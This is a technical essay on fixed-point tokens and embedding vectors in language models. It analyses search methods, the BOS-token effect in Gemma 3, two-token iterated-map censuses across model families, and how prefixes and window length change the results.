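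Other models are known to be sensitive to this choice. In an earlier experiment, Vera Zúñiga found that adding one token in front reduced the share of frozen trajectories from 74.4% to 24.1%. A nine-token prefix moved his fixed-point fraction across most of its range. Neither result is a count of fixed-point tokens in Gemma, so they make the BOS explanation more plausible but don't confirm it.

A model calculates the logit for a token s by taking the dot product of its final vector and an output vector for s. Some models store separate input and output vectors for each token, while others save memory by using the same vector for both. In EasyDeL, an open-source library for training models, the *gemma3 configuration* turns this sharing on by default.

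Sharing gives the input token a head start. The residual connections carry the embedding of the input token t, written eₜ, through the network, and the layers add a total update Δ. If we ignore the final normalization, the logit for s is

(eₜ + Δ) · eₛ = eₜ · eₛ + Δ · eₛ

For t itself, the first term is eₜ · eₜ, the squared length of its embedding. For another token it is usually much smaller, because most pairs of embeddings point in quite different directions. Token s therefore outranks t only if

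Δ · (eₛ − eₜ) > eₜ · eₜ − eₜ · eₛ

If there is no update, the left side is zero, and a token is a fixed point whenever its embedding has a larger dot product with itself than with any other embedding.

The head start can be large. Gemma 3 1B has 262,144 tokens, each with an embedding of 1,152 numbers. If the embeddings were random vectors of length 1, the dot product of a token's embedding with itself would be 1, and its dot product with another token's embedding would typically be about 0.03 in size. The largest dot product with any of the other 262,143 embeddings would be about 0.14. Real embeddings are not random, but the layers still have to cancel most of this head start before the model can predict a different token.

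Sharing embeddings alone can't explain the Gemma counts, because the three smaller Qwen 3 models also share theirs, and at most 0.61% of their tokens are fixed points. The two larger Qwen models, which have separate matrices, fall in the same range.

**Rescaled embeddings.** Gemma's code multiplies each embedding by the square root of its number of dimensions before the first layer. For the 1B model, this makes the first term in the logit formula about 34 times as large, so the update has to grow to match. Training can produce updates this large because Gemma's layers normalize their updates and multiply them by learned factors. Rescaling therefore matters only if the layers fail to produce the right update for this particular input.

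A combination of these causes fits the table better than any one of them. In training, Gemma 3 always had a BOS token to attend to when predicting what follows an ordinary token. In Liu's test, every attention head has to give its full weight to the token itself, which never happened in training. The layers may then fail to cancel the token's large embedding, and shared embeddings turn what is left into a prediction of the same token. Shared embeddings also favor predicting the same token in the smaller Qwen 3 models, but their training included ordinary tokens with nothing before them, so the layers could learn to cancel the embedding. This explanation is a conjecture, and it doesn't account for why instruction training roughly halves the Gemma counts.

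High shares of fixed-point tokens also occur in model families other than Gemma's. Pythia-410M had 8 fixed-point tokens among Vera Zúñiga's 3,471 strings. Its set differed from Mamba-370M's on 661 strings, so Mamba must have had at least 653, or 19%. The same calculation gives at least 12% for the recurrent model RWKV-4 430M and at least 8% for GPT-Neo 125M. These shares are not directly comparable with Liu's, because the models have different architectures and the strings are mostly common words.

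### The rerun that would decide

The most useful experiment would run Gemma 3 1B on every token twice, once alone and once after a BOS token, and record the probability and margin each time. The run with BOS would take about 10¹⁵ operations, or roughly a minute on the same processor as before. If adding BOS reduces the count from 217,240 to a few hundred, the missing BOS token is a necessary part of the explanation. If the count stays near 200,000, Gemma tends to repeat its first word even under normal conditions, and something else must be the cause.

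One control would be to put the end-of-document marker before each token for Qwen 3, since new documents follow that marker in its training data. If adding any prefix sharply reduces the count, Qwen's counts should fall by a factor similar to Gemma's. If only Gemma's count falls sharply, the problem is specific to a model trained with BOS.

The experiment should also use longer runs, going from one copy of each token to hundreds or thousands. Yona and colleagues' theorem shows that a prefix eventually stops mattering as the run grows, so if BOS suppresses the fixed points, their count should climb back toward 217,240.

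A researcher could test the role of shared embeddings by splitting the input token's logit into the part that comes directly from its embedding and the part that comes from the layers. The final normalization still allows this split because it rescales both parts equally. If the layers fail to cancel the embedding because BOS is missing, adding BOS should make the layers' part much more negative and leave the embedding's part unchanged apart from the rescaling. Replacing the output matrix of a trained Gemma model would not be a fair test, since the whole network was trained with the shared one.

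The question also applies to newer models such as Gemma 4. The code change *convert : set "add bos" == True for Gemma 4* (ggerganov, 2026) made llama.cpp, a widely used program for running open models, mark Gemma 4 as needing a BOS token. No published count appears to cover Gemma 4, and a search that copied Liu's sketch would omit the BOS token there too.

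## Searching for fixed points among embedding vectors

A transformer accepts any vector of the right length as input, whether or not it is the embedding of a token. The search for fixed points can therefore leave the vocabulary. For this purpose, *Defying Transformers* uses a function that takes one vector and returns another:

T(x) = yE

The model receives x in place of a token's embedding, with nothing before it, and outputs a probability distribution y. The embedding matrix E has one row per token, so yE is the probability-weighted average of the embeddings. A fixed-point vector is an x with T(x) = x. One position is enough here too, because Liu's proof for repeated tokens also works for repeated vectors.

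The embedding of a fixed-point token is almost never a fixed-point vector itself. Suppose the model gives token t, with embedding eₜ, a probability p of following itself, and let m be the weighted average of all the other embeddings. Then

T(eₜ) = p·eₜ + (1 − p)·m

The softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly 1, so T always moves eₜ part of the way toward m. If p is 99%, T moves eₜ only 1% of that distance, and an exact fixed-point vector should lie close by. If p is 0.002%, which can be enough to make t the most likely token in a large vocabulary, T moves eₜ almost all the way to m, and we have no reason to expect a fixed-point vector near the token.

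### At least one must exist

Two classical theorems give conditions under which a function has a fixed point. Banach's theorem, in the version in the University of Pennsylvania's *Contraction Mapping Principle*, concerns a function f that maps a complete metric space to itself. A metric space is a set with a distance d, and it is complete if it has no missing limit points. If there is a constant ρ, at least 0 and strictly less than 1, such that

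d(f(x), f(y)) ≤ ρ·d(x, y) for all x and y,

then f has exactly one fixed point. The University of Florida's *Contraction Mapping Theorem* adds that repeatedly applying f leads to this point from any start.

Liu loosely describes the condition as a requirement that the output never moves farther than the input does. This is too weak to guarantee a fixed point. The function x + 1 meets the requirement, since it keeps every distance the same, but it has no fixed point.

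Nothing in a language model's training forces T to shrink all distances. If T has two fixed-point vectors, it leaves the distance between them unchanged, so it cannot be a contraction. Liu found two or more such vectors in eight of his 20 models.

The theorem is still useful in a small region around a confident fixed-point token. When one token has nearly all the probability, a small change in the input usually changes the output distribution very little, so T is nearly flat there. Let g be the distance between eₜ and T(eₜ). If T multiplies distances by at most ρ < 1 inside a ball around eₜ, and the ball's radius is at least g/(1 − ρ), then T maps the ball into itself. Banach's theorem then guarantees exactly one fixed-point vector in the ball. With ρ = 0.5, this vector lies within 2g of eₜ.

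Brouwer's theorem, which Liu does not use, gives conditions that guarantee a fixed point somewhere in the whole space. The University of Basel's *Brouwer’s fixed point theorem* states that if a set D in n-dimensional space is nonempty, closed, bounded and convex, then any continuous function from D to itself has at least one fixed point in D.

The right set for a language model is the convex hull of its token embeddings, which contains every weighted average of them with nonnegative weights that add up to one. The hull is convex, and it is closed and bounded because the vocabulary is finite. T(x) is such an average for every x, so T maps the hull into itself. T is also continuous in exact arithmetic, because it combines continuous operations such as matrix multiplication, normalization and the softmax. T therefore has at least one fixed-point vector, and every fixed-point vector lies in the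 hull because T(x) always does.

The argument applies to all of Liu's models. It can fail for mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only a few of their subnetworks, because the output can jump when the choice of subnetworks changes.

A search that finds no fixed points for one of Liu's models has therefore missed at least one. However, Brouwer's theorem gives no method for finding a fixed point and does not guarantee that repeatedly applying T will lead to one.

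### A vocabulary of two tokens

A tiny example shows how a search can fail. Suppose that a vocabulary contains only the tokens A and B, and that each embedding is a single number, 0 for A and 1 for B. T(x) then equals the probability of B, because A contributes nothing to the average. If the logit of B exceeds the logit of A by a(x − 0.5), then

T(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(x − 0.5)))

When a is positive, the model favors the token closer to the input, and when a is negative, it favors the other one. Plain iteration replaces x with T(x) at every step. Damped iteration moves only a fraction α of the way:

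x ← (1 − α)x + αT(x)

The table compares three values of a, with α = 0.5 for the damped version.

| a | Fixed-point tokens | Fixed-point vectors | Plain iteration | Damped iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | A and B, each at 98% | 0.021, 0.5, 0.979 | reaches 0.021 or 0.979 | reaches 0.021 or 0.979 |
| 2 | A and B, each at 73% | 0.5 | reaches 0.5 | reaches 0.5 |
| −8 | none | 0.5 | ends up alternating between 0.021 and 0.979 | reaches 0.5 |

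For a = 8, each of the two tokens has a fixed-point vector close to it, and a third fixed point lies halfway between them. Plain iteration from 0.49 gives 0.480, 0.460, 0.421 and 0.347, and reaches 0.021 after ten steps. It converges to 0.021 from any start below 0.5 and to 0.979 from any start above 0.5, and stays at 0.5 only if it starts exactly there.

The slope of T explains this. Near a fixed point with slope s, each step of plain iteration multiplies the error by about s. The slope is 2 at the middle point, so the error doubles. At the outer points it is about 0.17, so the error shrinks quickly.

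For a = −8, the model predicts B from A and A from B, so there are no fixed-point tokens. The even mixture of the two is still a fixed-point vector. Its slope is −2, so plain iteration overshoots by more each time and ends in a cycle. A damped step multiplies the error by 1 − α + αs, which is −0.5 for α = 0.5 and s = −2, so the error shrinks. Damping doesn't help with the middle point for a = 8, because the slope there is 2 and the error grows by a factor of 1 + α for every positive α.

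When a = 2, both tokens pass Liu's token test, each with a 73% chance of following itself, but the only fixed-point vector is the even mixture. The slope of T is never steeper than |a|/4, so Banach's theorem guarantees exactly one fixed point whenever a is between −4 and 4. In this example, a token needs more than an 88% chance of following itself to have a fixed-point vector of its own. The threshold in a real model depends on its weights and will differ from token to token.

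### Two ways of searching

Liu first tried plain iteration. Each run started from a random vector scaled by the model's initializer range, which sets the spread of its weights before training. A run stopped when x and T(x) were less than 10⁻⁶ apart in Euclidean distance. He ran each model from ten starts in 32-bit arithmetic, discarded runs that did not converge, and counted two results as the same if they were within 10⁻⁴ of each other.

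Runs that converged typically did so within a few dozen steps. Liu let runs continue for up to 10,000 steps, and none that had failed to converge by step 200 did so later. The failed runs were therefore probably cycling or wandering rather than converging slowly. If each step multiplies the error by a constant factor, reducing the error from 1 to 10⁻⁶ takes 200 steps with a factor of about 0.93, and fewer than 10,000 steps even with a factor of 0.998.

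His other method is gradient descent. Unlike in training, the model's weights stay fixed, and the program adjusts x to reduce the distance between x and T(x). The program treats T(x) as a constant when it computes the gradient, instead of backpropagating through T. Liu found that this converged faster and gave better results.

The method is then closely related to damped iteration. Take the squared distance as the loss and call the constant c:

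L = ‖x − c‖², with gradient 2(x − c)

A gradient step with learning rate η, after putting T(x) back in for c, gives

x ← x − 2η(x − T(x)) = (1 − 2η)x + 2ηT(x)

This is damped iteration with α = 2η. Liu notes that a learning rate of η = 0.5 gives plain iteration, and any smaller rate gives a damped version.

Liu's experiments used the distance rather than its square. The gradient then always has length 1, so a basic gradient step moves x toward T(x) by a fixed distance η, no matter how close they already are. The program has to reduce η over time to settle on a point. He started η at 0.01, lowered it whenever progress stalled, and stopped once it reached 10⁻⁹. He also used AdamW, a standard optimizer that adds momentum and adjusts the step size separately for each coordinate.

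The table shows how many distinct vectors each method found.

| Model | Base, iteration | Base, gradient descent | Instruct, iteration | Instruct, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
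| Qwen 3 14B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Iteration found 19 vectors in total and gradient descent found 35, but gradient descent missed a few of the vectors that iteration had found. Iteration failed to find any for four of the 20 models, and gradient descent failed for only one, the base version of Gemma 3 1B.

Base models had more fixed-point tokens than instruct models, but gradient descent found fewer fixed-point vectors in the base models (15) than in the instruct models (20). The searches were very incomplete and found few vectors, so these counts aren't evidence that instruct models have more.

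Damping probably explains some of the extra vectors. In a space with many dimensions, a matrix J of derivatives replaces the slope. Plain iteration converges from nearby starts if every eigenvalue of J has an absolute value below 1. Damped iteration with a small enough α only requires every eigenvalue to have a real part below 1. It can therefore reach a vector with an eigenvalue of −2 that plain iteration cannot, as in the two-token example. Liu does not report eigenvalues, so plain iteration could instead have missed some of the extra vectors by chance.

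### Vectors that both searches miss

Ten random starts can easily miss a vector. If 10% of starts lead to it, the probability that ten independent runs all miss it is 35%, and if only 1% do, the probability is 90%. Liu says that ten trials should cover the most "popular" vectors, which is reasonable, but the number of unpopular ones remains unknown.

The searches found only a handful of vectors in models with hundreds of fixed-point tokens, probably for two reasons. Liu suspects that the stricter definition is partly responsible, and the two-token example with a = 2 shows how a token can pass the token test without a fixed-point vector nearby. The choice of starting points could matter just as much. Confident fixed-point tokens may have fixed-point vectors that a search reaches only from nearby, and a random starting vector is unlikely to be close to any particular token.

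A better search would start from the embedding of every fixed-point token. This would take about 24,000 forward passes for the 802 such tokens in the base version of Qwen 3 8B, at 30 steps each, which is fewer than the token test takes. It would also show which tokens have a fixed-point vector of their own and which only narrowly rank first.

More starting points would not be enough to find every fixed vector, because some repel both methods. In the two-token example, T(0) is above 0 and T(1) is below 1, so the graph of T must cross the line y = x from above to below at least once. Between two such crossings, it must cross back up with a slope greater than 1. The number of fixed points is odd unless the graph touches the line somewhere without crossing it.

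The same holds in higher dimensions. For a smooth map of this kind, each fixed point has a sign, which is the sign of the determinant of I − J, where I is the identity matrix. If none of these determinants is zero, the signs add up to +1. This standard strengthening of Brouwer's theorem has two consequences for Liu's table.

Any even count of fixed vectors is incomplete. Gradient descent found two in each of four Qwen base models, so it missed at least one in each.

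The larger counts imply even more missing vectors. Plain and damped iteration can settle only on fixed points with a positive sign, unless the starting point happens to be in exactly the right place. The signs must add up to +1, so five positive points require at least four negative ones. If the five vectors in the instruct version of Qwen 3 8B are distinct and exact fixed points, that model has at least nine fixed points in total.

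That condition may not hold, because a small gap between x and T(x) does not always mean x is close to a fixed point. If an eigenvalue of J is 0.999, a gap of 10⁻⁶ can leave x as much as 10⁻³ away from the fixed point. Two runs could then approach the same point and still end up too far apart for Liu to merge them.

Backpropagating through T would give the full gradient of the squared distance, 2(I − J)ᵀ(x − T(x)), where ᵀ marks the transpose. Gradient descent with this formula can reach fixed points of either sign, including the middle point in the two-token example. But it can also stall at a vector where the distance has a nonzero local minimum.

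Compute is not a serious obstacle. In *Memory Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2025) backpropagated through frozen models to optimize a single input vector for a different purpose, making the model write out a chosen text under greedy decoding. With Llama 3.1 8B, they succeeded for all 20 passages of about 1,000 characters from a recent blog post. Each passage took an average of about 700 steps, or two minutes on one A100 graphics processor. GPT-2 reproduced none of these passages, but did reproduce 11 of 20 shorter ones.

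### A missing factor for Gemma

Liu's sketch probably searches the wrong map for Gemma 3. In Hugging Face's library, the model multiplies each token's embedding by a constant, about 34 in the 1B model, when it looks the embedding up. A program that supplies a vector directly skips the lookup, and the later code does not apply the constant.

The sketch supplies x directly and compares it with an average of embeddings. If the sketch's embedding matrix contains the stored values, as its name suggests, the vector eₜ enters the network at 1/34 of the size it has when the model reads token t. Each layer normalizes the inputs to its attention and feed-forward parts, which removes most of this difference for those parts, but the residual connections carry the small vector forward. The layers' updates are then much larger relative to that vector than usual, so a token that predicts itself in the token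 test might not do so here.

This can be fixed by multiplying x by 34 before passing it to the model and leaving the rest of the program unchanged. Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point with or without the factor, so the zeros for Gemma 3 1B reflect failed searches. But if Liu's full program follows the sketch, the Gemma rows do not describe vectors that correspond to the model's normal token inputs.

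With the factor in place, Gemma would be the most interesting model to search, because the result could show whether its many fixed-point tokens are confident or marginal. If they are confident, iterating from their embeddings could find a huge number of separate vectors. If the runs instead all led to a few flat mixtures, most of the tokens would be only nominal fixed points.

### What the vectors consist of

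The output distribution at a fixed-point vector gives the weight of each token's embedding in the mixture that forms the vector. Liu gives two very different examples. In one, from OLMo 2 7B Instruct, 97% of the weight is on the token "<", which is also a fixed-point token of that model. We would expect this pattern near a token that the model maps to itself with high confidence.

In the base version of Qwen 3 0.6B, the token with the largest weight in the mixture is " Sudoku", at only 2.5%. The mixture must therefore contain at least 40 tokens, and probably many more. Such a small weight is no reason to think the vector has to do with Sudoku. A model that receives a blend of many embeddings may simply spread its prediction over many tokens, and the average of their embeddings is again a blend. The model has 160 fixed-point tokens, but none of them dominates the one vector that Liu found.

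Flat mixtures also differ from anything the model received in training, where every input was the embedding of one token. Sastre and Rosá found that a single artificial vector can make a model write more than 200 specific tokens, so a model's response to such a vector may reveal little about how it handles ordinary text.

A mixture can also contain control tokens such as end-of-document markers, which Liu's token test skipped.

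### Feeding a vector back

In exact arithmetic, a model that receives any number of copies of a fixed-point vector returns the same vector again, but Liu's vectors have an error of up to about 10⁻⁶, which further iteration could not reduce to zero. To see what happens to this error, he ran rollouts, repeatedly running the model and appending its output vector to the input until the sequence had 100 vectors. At each length, he measured the distance between the latest output and the original vector.

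For the base version of Qwen 3 1.7B, the distance stayed around 10⁻⁶ throughout the rollout. Liu calls this a stable fixed point. For the instruct version, the distance started at 2.09 × 10⁻⁶ and rose above 1 at some point in the rollout, which means it grew by an average of at least 14% per step.

This was the only unstable vector that plain iteration found. The additional vectors from gradient descent included some stable and some unstable ones. Some instability is expected, because damping can reach vectors that plain iteration moves away from.

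The unstable vector in Qwen 3 1.7B Instruct is more puzzling, since plain iteration converged to it. This is probably because a rollout keeps all the earlier vectors in the context, while plain iteration replaces the old vector at each step. Liu's proof implies that if all copies shift by the same small amount, the output changes just as it would for a single vector. But a shift in only the newest copy can have a larger effect.

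For example, suppose a shift of 1 in the newest copy changes the output by 1.5, and a shift of 1 in all the earlier copies together changes it by −1. Plain iteration shifts all the copies at once, so it multiplies an error by 0.5 and converges. In a rollout, the earlier copies keep their older, smaller errors, which offset little of the newest copy's error, so the error grows by nearly 50% per step. Liu did not measure these effects separately, so the example shows only that the two results are compatible.

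### Why 16-bit arithmetic fails

Liu also tried the searches in bfloat16 (BF16). Plain iteration usually did not converge to a point with low error, and gradient descent diverged before its loss became small enough. He concludes that the search needs more precision than BF16 offers.

The spacing of BF16 numbers is enough to explain this. Near 0.02, neighboring BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, compared with about 0.000000002 in the 32-bit format. If x and T(x) differ by the smallest possible amount in one coordinate of this size, their distance is more than 100 times Liu's tolerance. To pass, x and T(x) would have to agree exactly in nearly all of their thousand or more coordinates.

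Rounding also makes the position of a fixed point found by the search less precise. Rounding a vector of 1,000 numbers of about this size to BF16 moves it by roughly 0.001, ten times the distance within which Liu merges two results. A search in BF16 would therefore need a much looser tolerance and would have trouble telling a true fixed-point vector from one that the model only nearly maps to itself.

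## Following a two-token map from random starts

Testing the whole vocabulary shows which tokens a model would repeat, but not how often the model arrives at one of them from somewhere else. Vera Zúñiga measures this for a model that can see only two tokens at a time. He gives it a random pair, reads off the most likely next token, drops the older token of the pair and repeats the step with the new pair. The two-token map is therefore

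xₜ₊₁ = argmax p(x | xₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where argmax stands for the token x with the highest probability. Whatever the model's architecture, a trajectory that reaches the pair (t, t) stays at t forever if the model predicts t after that pair.

The table follows two invented models from the pair "violin", "7".

| Step | Model A reads | Model A predicts | Model B reads | Model B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
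| 1 | violin, 7 | full stop | violin, 7 | full stop |
| 2 | 7, full stop | newline | 7, full stop | newline |
| 3 | full stop, newline | newline | full stop, newline | The |
| 4 | newline, newline | newline | newline, The | end |
| 5 | newline, newline | newline | The, end | full stop |
| 6 | newline, newline | newline | end, full stop | newline |
| 7 | newline, newline | newline | full stop, newline | The |

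Model A settles on the newline, the token for a line break. Model B also reaches the newline but then moves on to "The". At step 7, Model B returns to the pair from step 3, so it repeats the same four tokens forever.

A census consists of 96 such trajectories, each starting from a random pair. The fixed-point fraction φ is the share that end on a token that repeats itself. The modal share is the share that end on the most common endpoint, whether or not that token repeats. Model A's trajectory counts toward φ. Model B's does not, but it can still count toward the modal share, presumably depending on where in the cycle the program stops.

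A large φ would be very unlikely if the map were random. If every pair of tokens from a 50,000-token vocabulary had a random successor, a trajectory would typically visit about 60,000 pairs before returning to an earlier one, and it would almost never end on one repeating token.

Vera Zúñiga sorts models into four classes by thresholds that he fixed before he saw the data.

| Class | φ | Modal share |
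|---|---|---|
| Funnel | at least 0.30 | at least 0.30 |
| Fragmented | at least 0.30 | below 0.20 |
| None | at most 0.10 | any |
| Borderline | all other combinations | all other combinations |

Many starts end on a repeating token in both a funnel and a fragmented model, but they share one token in a funnel and are spread over many in a fragmented model.

### Funnels and models without them

Vera Zúñiga ran the census twice on each of 17 pretrained models, with different random starts. Every model fell into the same class both times, and 15 had the same most common endpoint in both runs. Eight models were funnels, with φ from 0.328 to 1.000. These eight came from seven model families and five training corpora.

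With 96 starts, a φ near 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.05, so the classes are reliable for models far from a threshold. The class of the funnel at 0.328 is less certain, because if that is its true φ, about one in four new censuses would give a value below 0.30 and change its class.

Models from different families usually differ in both size and training data. To hold the data constant, Vera Zúñiga compared four families trained on The Pile, a large public collection of mostly English text. The four are Pythia and GPT-Neo, which are transformers from the research group EleutherAI, and RWKV and Mamba, which are recurrent.

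| Model | φ | Modal share | Most common endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.802 | 0.792 | newline |
| Pythia 160M | 0.432 | 0.432 | newline |
| Pythia 410M | 0.458 | 0.453 | newline |
| Pythia 1B | 0.365 | 0.406 | newline |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.052 | 0.464 | side |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.000 | 0.536 | newline |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.036 | 0.594 | newline |
| RWKV-4 169M | 0.000 | 0.474 | newline |
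| RWKV-4 430M | 0.010 | 0.521 | time |
| Mamba 130M | 0.000 | 0.573 | The |
| Mamba 370M | 0.010 | 0.823 | first |

Every Pythia model is classed as a funnel, and every other model as "none". The difference remains when the models are close in size. Vera Zúñiga had first compared Pythia 410M with GPT-Neo 2.7B, which is 6.6 times as large, so size could have explained the result. He then committed to withdrawing the claim if GPT-Neo 125M and Pythia 160M landed in the same class. They landed in different classes, with φ at 0.052 for GPT-Neo 125M and 0.432 for Pythia 160M.

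He also emphasizes that each family keeps its class across a 14-fold range of sizes for Pythia and a 22-fold range for GPT-Neo. This is correct, but φ changes a lot within Pythia, dropping from 0.802 in the smallest model to 0.365 in the largest one he tested, which is not far above the threshold. The larger Pythia models, which go up to 12 billion parameters, might not be funnels.

The comparison rules out training data and size as complete explanations for the split. Many other differences between the families could still explain it, such as the tokenizer, the optimizer and the order of the training data. The comparison also can't show whether the split would appear with a different corpus, because Pythia is the only funnel family among the Pile-trained models he tested.

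### Many fixed points, few arrivals

A model can have a high φ but few self-continuing tokens. In Vera Zúñiga's sweep over common strings, Pythia 410M had only eight, while GPT-Neo 125M, RWKV-4 430M and Mamba 370M each had hundreds. Yet nearly half of Pythia's random starts end on a repeating token, compared with 5% for GPT-Neo and 1% for RWKV-4 and Mamba.

This happens because a trajectory must reach a fixed point before it can stay there. For a trajectory to settle on t, the model must first read some other token followed by t and predict t again. At step 3 in the example above, Model A does this with the newline and Model B does not. Model B might still predict a newline after two newlines, but its trajectory never contains two in a row. One model can therefore have hundreds of self-continuing tokens that random starts almost never reach, and another can have a high φ because of a single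 token.

### The same destination, with or without a stop

The endpoints in the table suggest a pattern to Vera Zúñiga. All four Pythia models and the two larger GPT-Neo models end most often on the newline. GPT-Neo 2.7B does so more often than Pythia 160M, but its trajectories don't stay there. He proposes that φ is roughly a product:

φ ≈ (share of starts that end on the most common endpoint) × (whether that endpoint repeats itself)

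The second factor is close to 1 for Pythia and close to 0 for GPT-Neo. For each Pythia model, φ and the modal share differ by at most four of the 96 starts, compared with 40 to 54 for each GPT-Neo model. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training data may determine the first factor, and that some unidentified property of the trained network may determine the second. In separate tests, he found that Pythia 410M was still a funnel when near-duplicates were removed from its training data, and that the endpoints are common tokens but are not unusually likely to follow many different words.

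The product describes the two families well, but there are good reasons to doubt that it holds more generally. The models agree most on the endpoint in the comparison he emphasizes, where six of seven end on the newline. In his size-matched comparison, only three of seven do, and the others end on "time", "first", "side" and "The".

He also infers the second factor from φ instead of measuring it. GPT-Neo might fail to stay on the newline because it predicts something else after two newlines, or because it never produces two in a row. The distinction matters in Pythia 1B, where about 39 of the 96 starts end on the newline but only 35 end on any repeating token, so at least four trajectories were at the newline without having settled there. One forward pass on a pair of newlines would show which explanation is right for GPT-Neo.

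The product formula fails for fragmented models. Their modal share is below 0.20 by definition, so the product is also below 0.20, but their φ is at least 0.30. For example, the instruct version of Gemma 2 2B is fragmented and has a φ of 0.714. The formula can therefore work only for models with one dominant endpoint.

### A possible role for position encoding

Vera Zúñiga declines to attribute the split to architecture, because GPT-Neo is a transformer like Pythia but behaves like the recurrent models. He does not discuss position encoding, which would divide the four families the same way. Liu's proof that a model makes the same prediction from one copy of a token as from many applies to Pythia, which uses RoPE, but not to the other three.

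This could matter especially for the newline. In ordinary text, a second newline often follows the first, and then a new paragraph usually begins. A model that distinguishes two newlines from one might predict a word after the second. But when nothing precedes the newlines, Pythia produces the same output after one as after two, so if it predicts a newline after the first, it must predict another after the second. This is untested speculation, and it doesn't imply that RoPE models have more fixed points, since Pythia 410M has far fewer than the others.

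The other published values fit the idea. Six more RoPE models have a φ between 0.214 and 0.714 with no prefix, and GPT-2 Medium, which uses learned position vectors, has no dominant fixed point. This is weak support because Vera Zúñiga chose most of those RoPE models for having a φ that could rise or fall, which ruled out any with a φ of zero. BLOOM-3B would be a useful extra case because it uses ALiBi, which the proof also covers. It is in the census, but its class is unpublished.

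We could test this directly by comparing what GPT-Neo predicts after one newline with what it predicts after two. If it predicts a newline after one and a word after two, the explanation is plausible. If it predicts a word in both cases, the ability to count newlines is not what keeps it from settling on the newline.

### Nine tokens in front

All the values so far come from inputs with nothing before the two tokens. In *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points*, Vera Zúñiga puts a fixed prefix before the pair at every step. The map still updates only the pair, but the model now processes it with the prefix as context.

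He tested six models with a nine-token fragment of a table of contents. He also tried a single BOS token and got results for five of the models.

| Model | φ with no prefix | φ with nine tokens | φ with one BOS token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-1B-Base | 0.214 | 0.979 | 0.906 |
| Minerva-3B-base | 0.328 | 1.000 | about 0 |
| Pythia 410M, deduplicated | 0.427 | 0.016 | about 0 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 0.510 | 0.000 | about 0 |
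| SmolLM-1.7B | 0.562 | 0.000 | about 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.573 | 0.005 | not listed |

The nine-token prefix raises φ in two models and lowers it in four. The two models with the lowest φ without the prefix have the highest φ with it, so a ranking of models by φ is of little use unless it specifies the prefix.

The direction also depends on the text. Another nine-token fragment from the same source raised φ to 0.979 for Qwen1.5-1.8B, while SmolLM-1.7B stayed at zero. Prefix length doesn't explain the differences either. One model had a φ of 0.948 with no prefix, 0.005 after one BOS token, 1.000 after nine tokens of prose and 0.000 after nine tokens of chat markup.

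Random token pairs are very unusual inputs and could have made the models behave erratically, so Vera Zúñiga repeated the BOS test with pairs of neighboring tokens from real text. The effect kept its direction in all six models, and φ still rose to 0.964 in one of them. However, changing the starting pairs did alter φ, by 0.271 in one model with no prefix.

He proposed five general rules for the effect of a prefix, and withdrew each one when he tested more models or texts:

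- Prose and markup have different effects, and the direction depends on the model. This failed when he added models with a mid-range φ.
- A prefix can only lower φ. This fit all 18 tests on two instruct models, but seven base models then supplied two exceptions.
- No text raises φ in more than one model. A larger set of texts contradicted this.
- Some models can move in both directions and others can't. More kinds of text contradicted this too.
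- Instruct models resist any increase. The header of a source file in the programming language C then raised the instruct version of Gemma 2 2B from 0.714 to 0.917.

Most of these were strict rules that a single counterexample could refute. A weaker version of the last one might still hold, since texts raised φ in 1 of 24 cases for instruct models and 11 of 48 for base models. But with only two instruct models, this difference could easily be a coincidence. The strength of the attention sink did not predict the direction either.

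He later tried a sixth explanation, which extends the product formula to prefixes. In this explanation, the prefix selects the endpoint and the model determines whether that endpoint repeats. In one case, φ reached 0.995 even though the model never ranked the predicted endpoint as the most likely to follow itself. Different models rarely reached the same endpoint from a given prefix, and at most four of nine did. This is further evidence against models largely sharing their destinations.

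The BOS results give mixed evidence on position encoding. A prefix breaks Liu's equality between one copy and two, so a RoPE model can then distinguish them, as GPT-Neo can. After a BOS token, φ falls to about zero in four RoPE models, as we would expect if position encoding were the explanation. But it rises to 0.906 in Falcon3-1B, and Minerva-3B reaches 1.000 after nine tokens. A model can therefore be a funnel without the equality, so position encoding could be at most part of the explanation.

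### Longer windows

Vera Zúñiga also let the map read more than two tokens. The program keeps a window of the last W tokens and drops the oldest at each step. He ran six models without a prefix at windows of 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens. With two tokens, φ was between 0.22 and 0.70. With 16, it was exactly zero in four models and at most 0.10 in a fifth model.

His conclusion that the fixed-point structure exists only at short windows isn't quite right for RoPE models, which include all the models he names in these experiments. The proof in *Defying Transformers* shows that such a model makes the same prediction after 16 copies of a token as after two. Every token on which a trajectory can settle at a window of two is therefore still a fixed point at 16, apart from rounding errors. φ falls because random starts no longer reach the fixed points.

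A window filled with a single token t is harder to reach when the window is longer, because after t first appears, the model has to predict it again W − 1 times in a row, each time with some other tokens still in view. This takes one prediction at a window of two and 15 at a window of 16. If the model predicted t again in 80% of these mixed contexts, independently each time, 80% of first appearances of t would lead to a filled window at a window of two, but only about 3.5% would at a window of 16. The real chances are not independent, and a longer window also leaves more room for longer loops, such as repeated phrases.

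A simple check would be to fill the 16-token window with a fixed-point token, replace one copy with a random token, and follow the trajectory. This would show how strongly each fixed point attracts nearby contexts, which runs started from 16 random tokens cannot show if they never come near a fixed point.

Ordinary text generation is more like the long window than the short one, because the model reads the whole prompt and everything it has generated, so φ at a window of two is a poor guide to how often a model will fall into a one-token loop in practice.

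### A phase transition that came from the probe

The two-token map came from an experiment that misled Vera Zúñiga for four months. *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* describes a ring of 96 tokens. The program visits the positions in random order and replaces each token with one that the model samples after reading the r tokens before it.

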